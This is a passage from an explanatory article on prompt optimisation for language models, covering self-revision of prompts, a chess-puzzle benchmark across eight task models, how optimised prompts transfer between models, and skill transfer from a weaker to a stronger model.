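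Singhal and colleagues also asked each writer to revise its own earlier prompts after seeing new traces. The gains were under three points on every benchmark, except that the untrained Qwen model improved its weak PlanBench prompts by about nine points. A writer may have little to add to a prompt that already contains its best ideas. When every writer revised the untrained model's Enigmata prompts instead, the trained writer improved them by 9.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 and Claude Opus 5 by 2.0.

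The pattern was similar when a model rewrote its own prompts. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen3.5-4B got at least 90% of its final gain from the first round of rewriting. The final gain was 37 to 39 points at classifying questions and 13 to 15 points at sorting bank customers' queries. Hu and Tang didn't test any other writer under the same conditions, so these gains can't be credited to self-knowledge.

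### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimised prompt should also help other models if it mainly describes the task, but it may help only one model if it mainly corrects that model's habits. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tests this with puzzles that require every move to be correct. The researchers ran six optimisers on eight task models. When an optimiser needed a separate model to write prompts, they always used Gemini 3.5 Flash. It was not one of the eight, so the study never uses the same model as both writer and task model.

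| Task model | Accuracy with the starting prompt | Best average after optimisation | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | No |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | No |
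| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement | No |

No optimiser raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna. Two kept its original prompt, and one that added solved examples lowered its accuracy to 23.2%. The researchers did not correct for testing several optimisers on each model, so some of the smaller statistically significant gains could be due to chance.

They then took the best prompt for each of seven models and tested it unchanged on the other seven. The eighth model, Luna, supplied no prompt because its best one was the original. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Flash Lite had gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered the scores of five other models.

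The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a system that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. It raised the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with it, higher than the best average any optimiser achieved when working on DeepSeek directly. The researchers picked each prompt by its score on the same test puzzles, which probably inflated the results somewhat, especially on the models the prompts were optimised for.

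Skills can also transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one. In *SkillNEO* (2026), the researchers revised skills for 41 tasks using a smaller model, Mini, and gave them to a stronger one, Luna. Luna's average score rose from 63.9% to 74.4%. It scored higher on 11 tasks and lower on seven.

One of those tasks was to audit the outside software that a program depends on. Both models had included software that the task did not cover, and the revised skill spelled out the intended scope. Luna then got full marks, while Mini still made a formatting mistake. A task requirement like this one, or a company's rule on counting returned goods, should carry over to a new model, but worked examples chosen to suit the old model need testing again.
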